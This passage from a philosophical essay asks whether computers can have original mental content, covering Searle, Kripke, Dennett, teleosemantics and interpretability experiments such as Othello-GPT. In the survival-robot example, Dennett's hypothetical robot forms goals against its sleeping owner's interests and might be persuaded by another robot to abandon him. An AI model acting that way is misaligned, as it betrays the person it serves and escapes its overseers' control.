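Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) applies the argument about observers to consciousness. He calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent" description of continuous physical processes, and argues that dividing these processes into a finite set of meaningful states takes an agent that already has experiences. He concludes that a program can simulate consciousness but cannot produce it. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but does not claim to speak for the company (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). Like Searle, he does not limit consciousness to living things. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical makeup, but not because of its program.

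The reply from causal structure applies here too. Digital circuits sort continuous voltages into groups, since an input of 6.9 volts has the same effect on the next circuit as one of 7.1. Engineers chose where to put the boundary, but it would still be there if they disappeared. Lerchner could answer that having the same effect does not make two voltages *meaningful*. That seems right, but it is a point about content, not physics, and the Chinese Room argument already made it.

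*Computation Enables Action*, a response published on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is absurd to call machine consciousness impossible, since there is "nothing magical about biological brains". On its own, this remark does not address Lerchner's position, which doesn't require brains to be magical or even to be the only things that can be conscious.

### Quus and the argument from indeterminacy

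The circuit that computes both "and" and "or" is a small example of a more general problem, which Saul Kripke made famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus":

$$
x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
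$$

All the person's past answers fit both functions, so they don't explain why the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 rather than 5. Recalling having learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result, doesn't help, because the sceptic can say that "counting" also had an unusual meaning all along. The child who thought that numbers eventually return to zero had a similar misunderstanding in real life.

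Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used this problem to argue that conceptual thought is not wholly physical:

1. Some thinking has a completely definite form. A person who adds is really adding, and not doing something that merely resembles it so far.
2. No physical process has such a definite form, because it always fits other functions equally well.
3. So such thinking cannot be wholly a physical process.

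On this view, a pocket calculator lights up shapes that people use for adding, but does not itself add. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about this much. Searle also argued that the symbols in the Chinese Room could just as well stand for chess moves or stock-market predictions. Ross also denies that patterns or functions among physical states are definite enough, so he would not accept a program's causal structure as an answer.

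The parity reply is that brains are physical too, and a brain has performed only a finite number of sums, so if no physical process adds, no brain does. Ross welcomes this conclusion because he thinks people do more than their brains can. But anyone who believes that people think with their brains alone has to reject Ross's argument, and so cannot use it against computers. That includes Searle, who holds that brains cause minds.

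It is also doubtful that an immaterial mind would solve Kripke's problem. His sceptic was asking for any fact, physical or not, that makes "plus" mean plus. To say that the mind simply grasps addition is to assert such a fact without explaining it, and Kripke thought it was desperate to treat it as a basic, unexplained state. Ross's defenders answer that people must sometimes have thoughts with a definite form, because otherwise nobody could reason validly, including anyone who argues against Ross. This is a good reason to accept the first step, but it doesn't support the second.

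The second step can be challenged because a physical thing has dispositions as well as a past. A mechanical adding machine that nobody has ever used for 68 + 57 would still show 125, because its wheels would add 8 and 7, show 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12. To compute quus, it would need an extra part that detected numbers of 57 or more and made the answer 5. Anyone can open the machine and see that it has no such part.

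Kripke had two objections to answers of this kind. One is that every machine is finite. If ours can hold only eight digits, the way its wheels work is consistent with both addition and a function that differs from addition only for longer numbers. But people are finite too, and nobody lives long enough to add numbers with a trillion trillion digits. If people can add despite this limit, it is unclear why a machine couldn't.

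His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a worn tooth makes the machine show 124 for 68 + 57. It is now disposed to give that answer, but we would say it is making a mistake, not correctly computing something other than addition. A mistake requires a standard for what the machine should do, and its dispositions determine only what it will do. The natural answer is that the machine's function, which is to add, supplies the standard. An ordinary adding machine gets that function from its makers and users, so the content is derived after all. If a physical system could get a function in some other way, from natural selection or from training, the second step of Ross's argument would be in doubt.

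### What these arguments rule out

Searle ends his 1980 paper by separating questions about machine thought that people often confuse. He says that a machine could obviously think, because humans are machines. A manufactured machine could think too, he says, if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, perhaps even with different chemistry. He also thinks it trivially true that a digital computer could think, since he believes the brain can be described as one. He denies only that something could think *solely* because it was running the right program. Lerchner's conclusion about consciousness is limited in much the same way. Ross's conclusion is broader. If he is right, no purely physical machine could have conceptual thoughts, and neither could a brain by itself.

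Searle claims more than this about actual computers. He says that their understanding is "zero", rather than partial or incomplete. That follows from the claim that a program is not enough for understanding only if a computer has nothing else relevant to understanding. Searle says it doesn't, writing that the computer has nothing more than he has in the room. That assumption may have been fair to Schank's programs, which people wrote by hand to answer a few questions about restaurants. It needs a separate defence for a robot whose states depend on what is in front of its camera, or for a language model whose training adjusted its weights according to how well it predicted what people had written. These facts are not part of the program in Searle's sense, because a program with the same form could have come about by accident and run on a machine with no camera.

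## Dennett's vending machine and where content comes from

A machine makes a mistake only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do. If people alone could decide what that is, a computer would have only derived content, even with a camera or a long training history. In 1987 Daniel Dennett used the example of a vending machine to argue that human thoughts have derived content too.

### From the United States to Panama

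An American drinks machine contains a device that accepts US quarters. When it accepts something, it enters a state that Dennett labels Q, and we could loosely say that Q means "a quarter has just gone in". Some kinds of metal slug put the device into Q as reliably as quarters do, and physics explains both cases equally well. Accepting a slug counts as an error only because the people who design, own and use such machines want them to detect quarters.

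Someone then moves the machine to Panama. American mints made the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard vending machine can't tell the coins apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, Dennett thinks it correctly identifies even the first one it accepts. If the machine arrives by accident, Q means nothing at first, and acquires its new content when someone notices that the machine is useful and starts using it.

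| Situation | What Q is about | When Q is in error |
|---|---|---|
| In use in the United States | US quarters | When a slug or a quarter-balboa causes it |
| In Panama by accident, before anyone has a use for it | Nothing, according to Dennett | Never |
| In use in Panama to detect quarter-balboas | Quarter-balboas | When a slug or a US quarter causes it |

Nothing inside the machine changes between these situations. The middle one is debatable, since a machine that has accepted more than a million quarters might still be a quarter-detector that is now making mistakes. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact to discover, and that some ways of talking about the machine are just more useful than others.

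Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett says the same about people. Suppose that Jones, who knows horses well, wakes up on a planet that instead has schmorses, animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. He sees one and thinks what he would express by saying "there's a horse". Dennett's opponents hold that Jones must either wrongly believe that he sees a horse or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse. Dennett denies that there has to be a fact about which he believes. On the first morning, Jones seems clearly wrong, because he learned the word from horses. After thirty years among schmorses, this is much less clear, and it is hard to say what hidden fact about him could determine when his thoughts stopped being about horses and started being about schmorses.

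### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's other example is a far more independent machine. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to build a road through it. So the sleeper builds a robot to carry the capsule, and designs it to find energy, notice dangers and make its own plans. It may have to compete or cooperate with other robots on similar missions. It will form secondary goals that no designer foresaw, and another robot might even persuade it to give up its owner for some other cause.

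If artifacts can have only derived content, the robot's plans are about things only because of its sleeping owner's purposes. Dennett replies that people would then be in the same position. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, which natural selection built to carry genes into the future. People often have interests that conflict with spreading their genes, but the robot's goals could also conflict with its owner's interests. Dennett concludes that the content of human thoughts derives from natural selection just as the content of the robot's plans derives from its owner.

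Dennett admits that the sleeper is a conscious designer who thinks about the future, while genes can't think or plan at all. He doesn't think this difference matters, because a process can produce good designs without understanding them. He later developed the point in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, which takes its title from a nineteenth-century critic. The critic complained that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett agrees that the theory implies this, and thinks the theory is correct. He credits Turing with a similar discovery, that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

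### Whether all content could be borrowed

Searle, Fodor and Dretske disagree about a great deal, but all three hold that human thoughts have original content and that the vending machine's states do not. There is a simple argument for their view. Words on a page get their content from people's thoughts. If thoughts got their content from something else, that thing would need content too, and so on. Some content must therefore be original, or there would be none to derive.

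Dennett agrees that the borrowing of content has to stop somewhere. He says that if anything has original content, natural selection does, although selection represents nothing. That need not defeat his view, because selection could produce content without having any. Denying this would require something like Locke's principle that a cause must contain the powers of its effect.

Dennett seems to use "derived" in a wider sense than his opponents do. An encyclopedia gets its content from people, but natural selection isn't a person, and Dennett is speaking metaphorically when he writes about what "Mother Nature" had in mind. Content that comes from natural selection therefore counts as original, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation or purpose. A history of selection would explain how the content came to be original without making it derived.

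Searle would reject this explanation. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argues that functions depend on observers. The heart causes blood to circulate, but people call this its function only because they value life. On this view, selection produces causes and effects but no standard by which a state could be wrong. Defenders of natural functions reply that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which would be true even if nobody valued anything. This seems enough for the modest sense of "function" they need, though it doesn't show that organisms *ought* to do what their ancestors did.

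Dretske looked to learning as the source of natural functions. In correspondence with Dennett about the survival robot, he accepted that engineers could build a machine that *acquired* original content by learning from its surroundings, but not one that had such content as soon as it was built. Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still getting its meaning, and a later period, when it can be mistaken. An animal's life has no such line. The objection has less force against a language model whose developers stop adjusting its weights on a definite date, though it is still unclear why errors should become possible only on that date.

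Dennett's argument leaves his opponents with a problem, even if "derived" is the wrong word for human content. If the content of a thought depends on history, the thinker may have no special authority about what that content is, and the history may not settle every question about it. How serious the problem is depends on what makes a state about one thing rather than another, and there are four main theories of that.

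### Causes and information

Dretske's early theory began with information. Roughly, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if, in the right background conditions, $P(p \mid s) = 1$. Other theorists require only that $s$ make $p$ more likely (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*).

Suppose people put 1,100 objects into an American vending machine. It accepts 990 quarters and 10 slugs, and rejects 100 washers and other objects. The probability of a quarter given Q is then 0.99, so by the strict definition Q does not carry the information that a quarter has gone in, only that a quarter *or a slug* has. That is true every time, so if it is the content of Q, the machine never makes a mistake. The weaker definition is no better, because Q raises the probability of a slug (from about 0.009 to 0.010) as well as that of a quarter (from 0.90 to 0.99), so Q would be about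 slugs too.

This is the problem of misrepresentation. If a state's content is whatever causes it, errors count as correct. Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to functions. In an example of Goldstein and Levinstein's, a painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras make people think of zebras. Zebras would still do so even if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. This doesn't give the vending machine content of its own, because slugs would put it into Q even if quarters had never existed. Appealing to the fact that people built it for quarters brings in their purposes again. Dennett also doubts that Fodor's solution works for people, because the solution needs an independent reason to say that a thought is about horses alone rather than horses and anything that looks like one.

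A trained network's activations can carry information about the world even if it has only ever received text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write affects the network's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such links need not be direct. A drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the reading carries information about the storm without being caused by it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) compare the network with people who have never been near enriched uranium. These people's thoughts are still about enriched uranium because they learned about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way.

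In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages, though it has never seen a coconut. Bender and Koller think it would not know what "coconut" meant, but that is mainly a claim about understanding, and the octopus could still have states that carry information about coconuts. A greater problem for the informational theory is that people often write about things that are absent or fictional. An activation that goes with real cats probably also goes with cartoon cats and jokes about cats. If everything that triggers the activation is part of its content, the network can't be wrong about cats any more than the vending machine can be wrong about quarters.

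### Functions and Swampman

Teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, handles error better. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts survived and spread by doing so. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking flies and still occur when there is no fly. For the vending machine, people do the selecting that evolution did for hearts. When the Panamanian company chooses the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it gives Q a new function and so a new content.

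Frogs are the standard natural example. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye can be described as wrongly signalling a fly or as correctly signalling a small dark moving thing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that frogs kept the habit of snapping because the small dark things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Karen Neander, writing about toads, thinks their perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects. These philosophers agree about the evolutionary history but disagree about the content. Their disagreement gives some support to Fodor's complaint, reported in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), that functions leave content indeterminate in this way.

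Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is the best-known objection to teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing his articles. It has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics nothing inside it has a function and none of its thoughts are about anything. Many people find this unbelievable. Davidson accepted it, because the copy can't *recognize* friends it has never met.

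*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports a compromise from Shea, who accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. Shea thinks functions can come from learning, or from a behaviour's contribution to keeping an individual going, as well as from evolution, so Swampman could acquire them after a while. Similarly, the vending machine that reaches Panama by accident lacks settled content until someone puts it to work.

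A neural network could be a Swampman too. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. Both networks would give the same answers to every question, but according to teleosemantics, only the trained one would have states with content. It is hard to believe that two files of identical numbers could differ in this way. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that photographs of identical twins can also be indistinguishable, yet each is a photograph of only one twin because of how it was made.

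*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies a different limit. Selection can settle what a state is about only if the rest of the system already uses that state in an organized way, and teleosemantics does not explain how such use began. On this theory, an activation that later layers of a network do not use has no content, however long the network was trained.

### Interpretation

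According to Dennett's own theory, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes his example of a chess program, whose next move is much easier to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by following its circuits. Davidson was also an interpretationist but set a higher standard. He thought that an interpreter must be able to see a believer as largely rational and largely right about the world, and that only creatures who could interpret others' speech had thoughts.

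Critics object that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. We can predict the vending machine by supposing that it wants quarters and believes it has just received one. Dennett can answer that this supposition adds nothing, because "disks of a certain weight and size trip the switch" is just as short and also predicts what the machine will do with slugs. A physical description of the chess program is hopelessly long, and someone who used it would miss a real pattern. But there is no clear point at which a pattern becomes rich enough to count as belief.

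In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett notes that critics have attacked, often intemperately, the idea that intentionality depends on a stance people are free to adopt or not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises a related objection, that such accounts establish at most "as-if" agency. The objection assumes that there is a further, genuine kind of agency for the system to lack. Dennett denies this, so the critic needs to say what that further kind is.

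People already explain what language models do by talking about what the models know or want. Goldstein and Levinstein think such explanations are good only if a model's outputs are stable enough to look like the pursuit of goals. In 2024 they found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) is more generous. It rejects the distinction between original and derived content for both brains and machines, and its test for content is what a sufficiently capable questioner could identify from a system's outputs. On this view, how the system came to be that way bears on whether it understands, but not on whether its states have content.

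### Consciousness and the hieroglyph copier

Searle is the best-known defender of the view that content depends on consciousness. Keshet's requirement that a state have meaning for its subject leads to a similar view of language models. The vending machine is not a subject, so its state Q is not about anything in its own right. The same would be true of a trained network unless it were conscious, although Keshet leaves open the possibility that original content is physical.

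This view has difficulty with unconscious beliefs. A sleeping shopkeeper in Panama still believes that quarter-balboas are money, though she has no conscious thought of them. Searle answers that an unconscious state has content if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. The sleeping shopkeeper then has a physical state that would cause certain conscious thoughts, so content depends partly on what a state can cause. Psychologists also explain behaviour by unconscious states that people could never bring to mind, such as the rules speakers use to recognize grammatical sentences. Searle has to deny that those states have content.

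Even if content requires consciousness, consciousness may not be enough. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs but cannot read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs have meaning only for people who know the language. Krzanowski concludes that a conscious language model could produce text that meant nothing to it. For its states to have meaning of their own, it would also need beliefs that could be right or wrong for the model itself.

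The example supports this limited conclusion, but it doesn't show that consciousness is irrelevant to content, and Krzanowski doesn't claim it does. The copier has other conscious thoughts that are about something, such as the shape of the next sign.

Krzanowski goes further and, like Keshet, argues from the training objective that current models have no meaning of their own. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense, which shows that fluency is poor evidence of meaning. But a model trained on ordinary text may also have learned things it could not have learned from nonsense, such as which cities are capitals. Krzanowski allows that the right standards could in principle emerge from a complex enough organization, and denies only that current models have such an organization. Whether he is right about current models depends partly on how training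 has changed them.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

The training program adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent. At each step, it uses a random sample of the data to find the direction that reduces the penalty $L$ fastest, and moves the weights a small distance that way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In natural selection, by contrast, organisms vary at random and some leave more descendants than others.

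Goldstein and Levinstein think that gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection for teleosemantics. Patterns of weights that reduce errors persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They accept that the weight changes are not random but see no reason why this should matter, since both processes provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection, while noting the same objection about randomness. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) finds the variation that selection needs within the network itself. On this account, a large network contains many patterns of weights, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest.

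Coelho Mollo and Millière are less sure that networks undergo the right kind of selection, but they note that on some leading theories learning is enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* concludes that theories that allow only evolutionary history to ground content will have trouble accounting for what language models can represent.

Randomness does seem irrelevant, because having a function depends on being there because of what one did. A single step of gradient descent only partly fits this description, since the program sets a new weight because of what that weight is *likely* to do. Many thousands of steps fit it better, because a pattern that helps the network predict text survives and grows stronger for that reason.

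It is harder to say *which* functions training produces. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people usually write. As with the vending machine in Panama, the internal state is the same and only the standard has changed. Williams thinks the model's training determines the standard. The first stage rewards probable text, whether it is true or false. In later training, human reviewers rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, so an answer's truth can affect whether the model keeps giving answers like it.

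Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that human feedback gives a model the function of producing true statements, beyond its immediate function of predicting the next token. They conclude that some models trained only on text may have states that are about the world in their own right, while some that learn to match pictures with captions do not. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful, at least about the first stage of training, for which it says any function involving the world is hard to identify. Krzanowski thinks that even human feedback doesn't give a model intentionality, though it may refine the model's outputs.

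The doubts about the first stage are probably too strong. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, but eyes still have the function of seeing, because seeing helped. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could similarly be a means of predicting the next word, for example in a physics textbook. Williams agrees that this could happen, but points out that a network might instead rely only on which words tend to occur together. We would have to examine the network to find out which it does.

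The case for human feedback, however, is weaker than it looks, because reviewers reward answers they *think* are true. If they had not heard about Kraków either, they would go on rewarding "Warsaw", so perhaps the model's function is only to give answers that reviewers approve of. This is the same problem as the frog's, with approval in place of small dark things. But developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and there a correct answer earns the reward whatever anyone believes.

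### What a computer would need to originate content

On a purely informational theory, even the vending machine has some content of its own. Its state Q carries the information that a disk of a certain weight and size has gone in, regardless of what anyone wants the machine for. But Q can't misrepresent this, so it is more like smoke that means fire than like a belief. A computer would need more than this kind of information to misrepresent anything.

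Some computers may meet the condition that teleosemantics sets for having content. A program that people wrote line by line, such as one that answers questions about restaurants, has the functions they gave it. In a trained network, people chose the data and the penalty, but nobody decided what most of the activations should stand for. If training has given one of them the function of tracking which city is a country's capital, it has that content whether or not anyone reads it that way. Human purposes are still part of the network's history, but they are also part of the history of a dog bred to find truffles, and nobody thinks the dog's sense of smell is about truffles only because of what the breeder wanted. A critic could answer that dogs' noses had natural functions long before there were breeders, while a network has no functions older than its developers' purposes. Coelho Mollo and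 Millière would reply that *how* a model's states came to have content, which may well involve people, is a different question from *whether* they now have it without an interpreter.

Dennett denies that people have a special ability to originate content that computers lack, so on his view a computer whose behaviour was as rich as a person's would have beliefs in the same sense a person does. If content depends on consciousness instead, no history of training is enough to give a computer's states content unless the computer is conscious. Krzanowski would also require the computer to have beliefs that can be right or wrong for the computer itself.

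None of these theories implies that a computer with original content has created a new concept. It may have acquired the concept from the people who wrote its training text, as children acquire most of theirs from the people around them.

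## Othello-GPT and the evidence for representations inside networks

Under some theories, a trained network can have content of its own, but only if training has produced internal states that track something and guide what the network does. Experiments can test whether a given network has such states. A well-known line of experiments began with a board game, where researchers know exactly what there is to represent.

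### A network trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a language model only memorizes which words tend to follow which, or also represents whatever produced the words. They chose Othello, a game for two players with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

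Othello-GPT had the same design as early GPT language models but a vocabulary of only 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It started from random weights and learned to predict the next move. Its training data did not include the rules or any description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

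The version trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network's error rate on games outside the training data was still only 0.02%, so it was not simply repeating what it had been trained on.

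### Reading the board from the activations

The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a given fact from a network's activations. Each probe received the 512 numbers that one layer had computed after a series of moves, and classified a given square as empty, black or white. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of these numbers before choosing the most probable label. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can do more computation of its own.

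| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of 47%, but the untrained network is a more useful control. The list of moves fully determines the board, so even a random network passes on some information about it, and a powerful enough probe could work out the rest by itself. The nonlinear probe evidently could not, since it was wrong about a quarter of the squares when it read the untrained network. When it read the network trained on random games, it was wrong about roughly one square per board. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to track the discs.

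The linear probes did badly, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the network sorts discs into the current player's and the opponent's ("mine" and "yours") rather than black and white. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

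These labels suit the task because a legal move has to trap the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so one rule in terms of "mine" and "yours" covers both players. The finding also bears on the claim that a machine's states stand for something only because people interpret them that way. The researchers first tried the labels that people normally use for Othello, but these fitted the activations much less well than "mine" and "yours", which nobody had designed into the network. How well a label fits therefore depends on the network, not only on what people choose to call its states.

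### Changing the board

A successful probe is still weak evidence that a network represents something, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. Engine noise carries information about a car's speed, for example, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the car down. Similarly, a network's activations might carry information about the board as a by-product of some other method of choosing moves.

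An intervention tests for use by changing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as it should. Suppose that E6 holds a white disc. Li and colleagues wanted to make the network predict moves as if the disc were black. They adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L\big(p(x), B'\big)}{\partial x},$$

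where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $L$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They had to do this at several successive layers, because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still reflect the original board. Then they let the network finish its computation. If $B'$ had ten legal moves, they compared those ten with the network's top ten predictions and counted the moves that were wrongly included or left out.

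On 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the network's predictions after the intervention had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the altered board, against 2.68 for its original predictions. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the better test because the network cannot have seen them in training, and its predictions still followed the rules for the altered board.

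Nanda and colleagues got similar results by a simpler method. They turned one of "your" discs into one of "mine" by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The model then made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02.

These results are much stronger evidence than a probe alone, but they do not show that the network always relies on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onward, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are likely to be legal moves, so the network may have shortcuts. But interventions on 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network probably uses the board together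 with other methods.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to seven language models they trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and very similar features across models. These results make it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one small network, but they provide less evidence about how the other networks use the information.

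### Accurate predictions without the right law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give the best reason to be cautious about this evidence. They distinguish predicting well from having a coherent model of the domain, and illustrate the difference with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

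Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (a score of 1 means no error at all). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

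$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's answers fitted a different and senseless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

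The comparison was not quite fair, because the network saw only positions, and a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. But Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two correct forces from each system in the test. Within one system only the distance changes, so a learner that had anything like Newton's law could have worked out the rest from those two. The failure therefore seems real, but *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later study of the same problem, points out that its cause is less clear.

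Despite this result, the network may well represent the shape of an orbit without representing force, as Kepler did. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse. The network was trained only to predict the next position, and Kepler's geometry was enough for that. The experiment shows that a network can make excellent predictions without grasping the laws behind them.

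Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. They reasoned that a network with a model of the board should use it when learning something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. Then they checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. All the sequences came from 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders, so the network could not succeed just by using which squares were occupied. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 after learning Othello, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Learning the game apparently did not make the network more likely to treat the same board in the same way.

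This result is hard to reconcile with the success of the interventions, but the two experiments measure different things. Li and colleagues changed what a network represented while it was predicting moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues studied what a network learned from further training. Othello-GPT's activations contain more than the board, including which discs the last move flipped, and a network learning arbitrary labels from 100 examples may use any of this information. So a network could use the board to predict moves but not for anything else. That would still be an important limitation, because people who know where the discs are can use that knowledge to answer many kinds of questions.

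When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the networks often drew it wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues connect this with other research, which found that an Othello network relied on a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, rather than one coherent model. They acknowledge that their method can only test for a model of the domain that researchers have already thought of, and cannot discover what a network uses instead.

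### Concepts that a model can put into words

Researchers have since done similar experiments on the large models behind chat assistants. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mostly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

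The method measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, now or later. For layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at that layer and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those at the last layer and the same or a later position. The average is over positions in 1,000 different texts. Averaging matters because a direction that makes the model say "spider" in one particular sentence may do something else elsewhere. Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

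For example, the researchers asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the expected new answer the top-ranked one 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time for a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

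Swapping the animals had to be done earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, typically by about 17% of its depth. This is what one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number, rather than if the "ant" direction were just partly mixed with "6".

Another experiment comes closer to testing the generality constraint, the requirement that a concept can enter many different thoughts. The researchers made the same swap, from "France" to "China", in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and every answer changed to fit China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. A state that different computations can use in this way is more like a concept than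 anything in Othello-GPT, which has only one task. But close to half of the swaps failed even at double strength, so either the model lacks such states for many concepts or the method does not find them.

Gurnee and colleagues also give a clear example of information that is present in a model but not used for a particular task. They showed the model passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" in readings of its internal state, whatever they asked it to do. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that internal state. The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe that found "Spanish" during the writing task would have been accurate, even though the state it detected had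 no noticeable effect on the writing.

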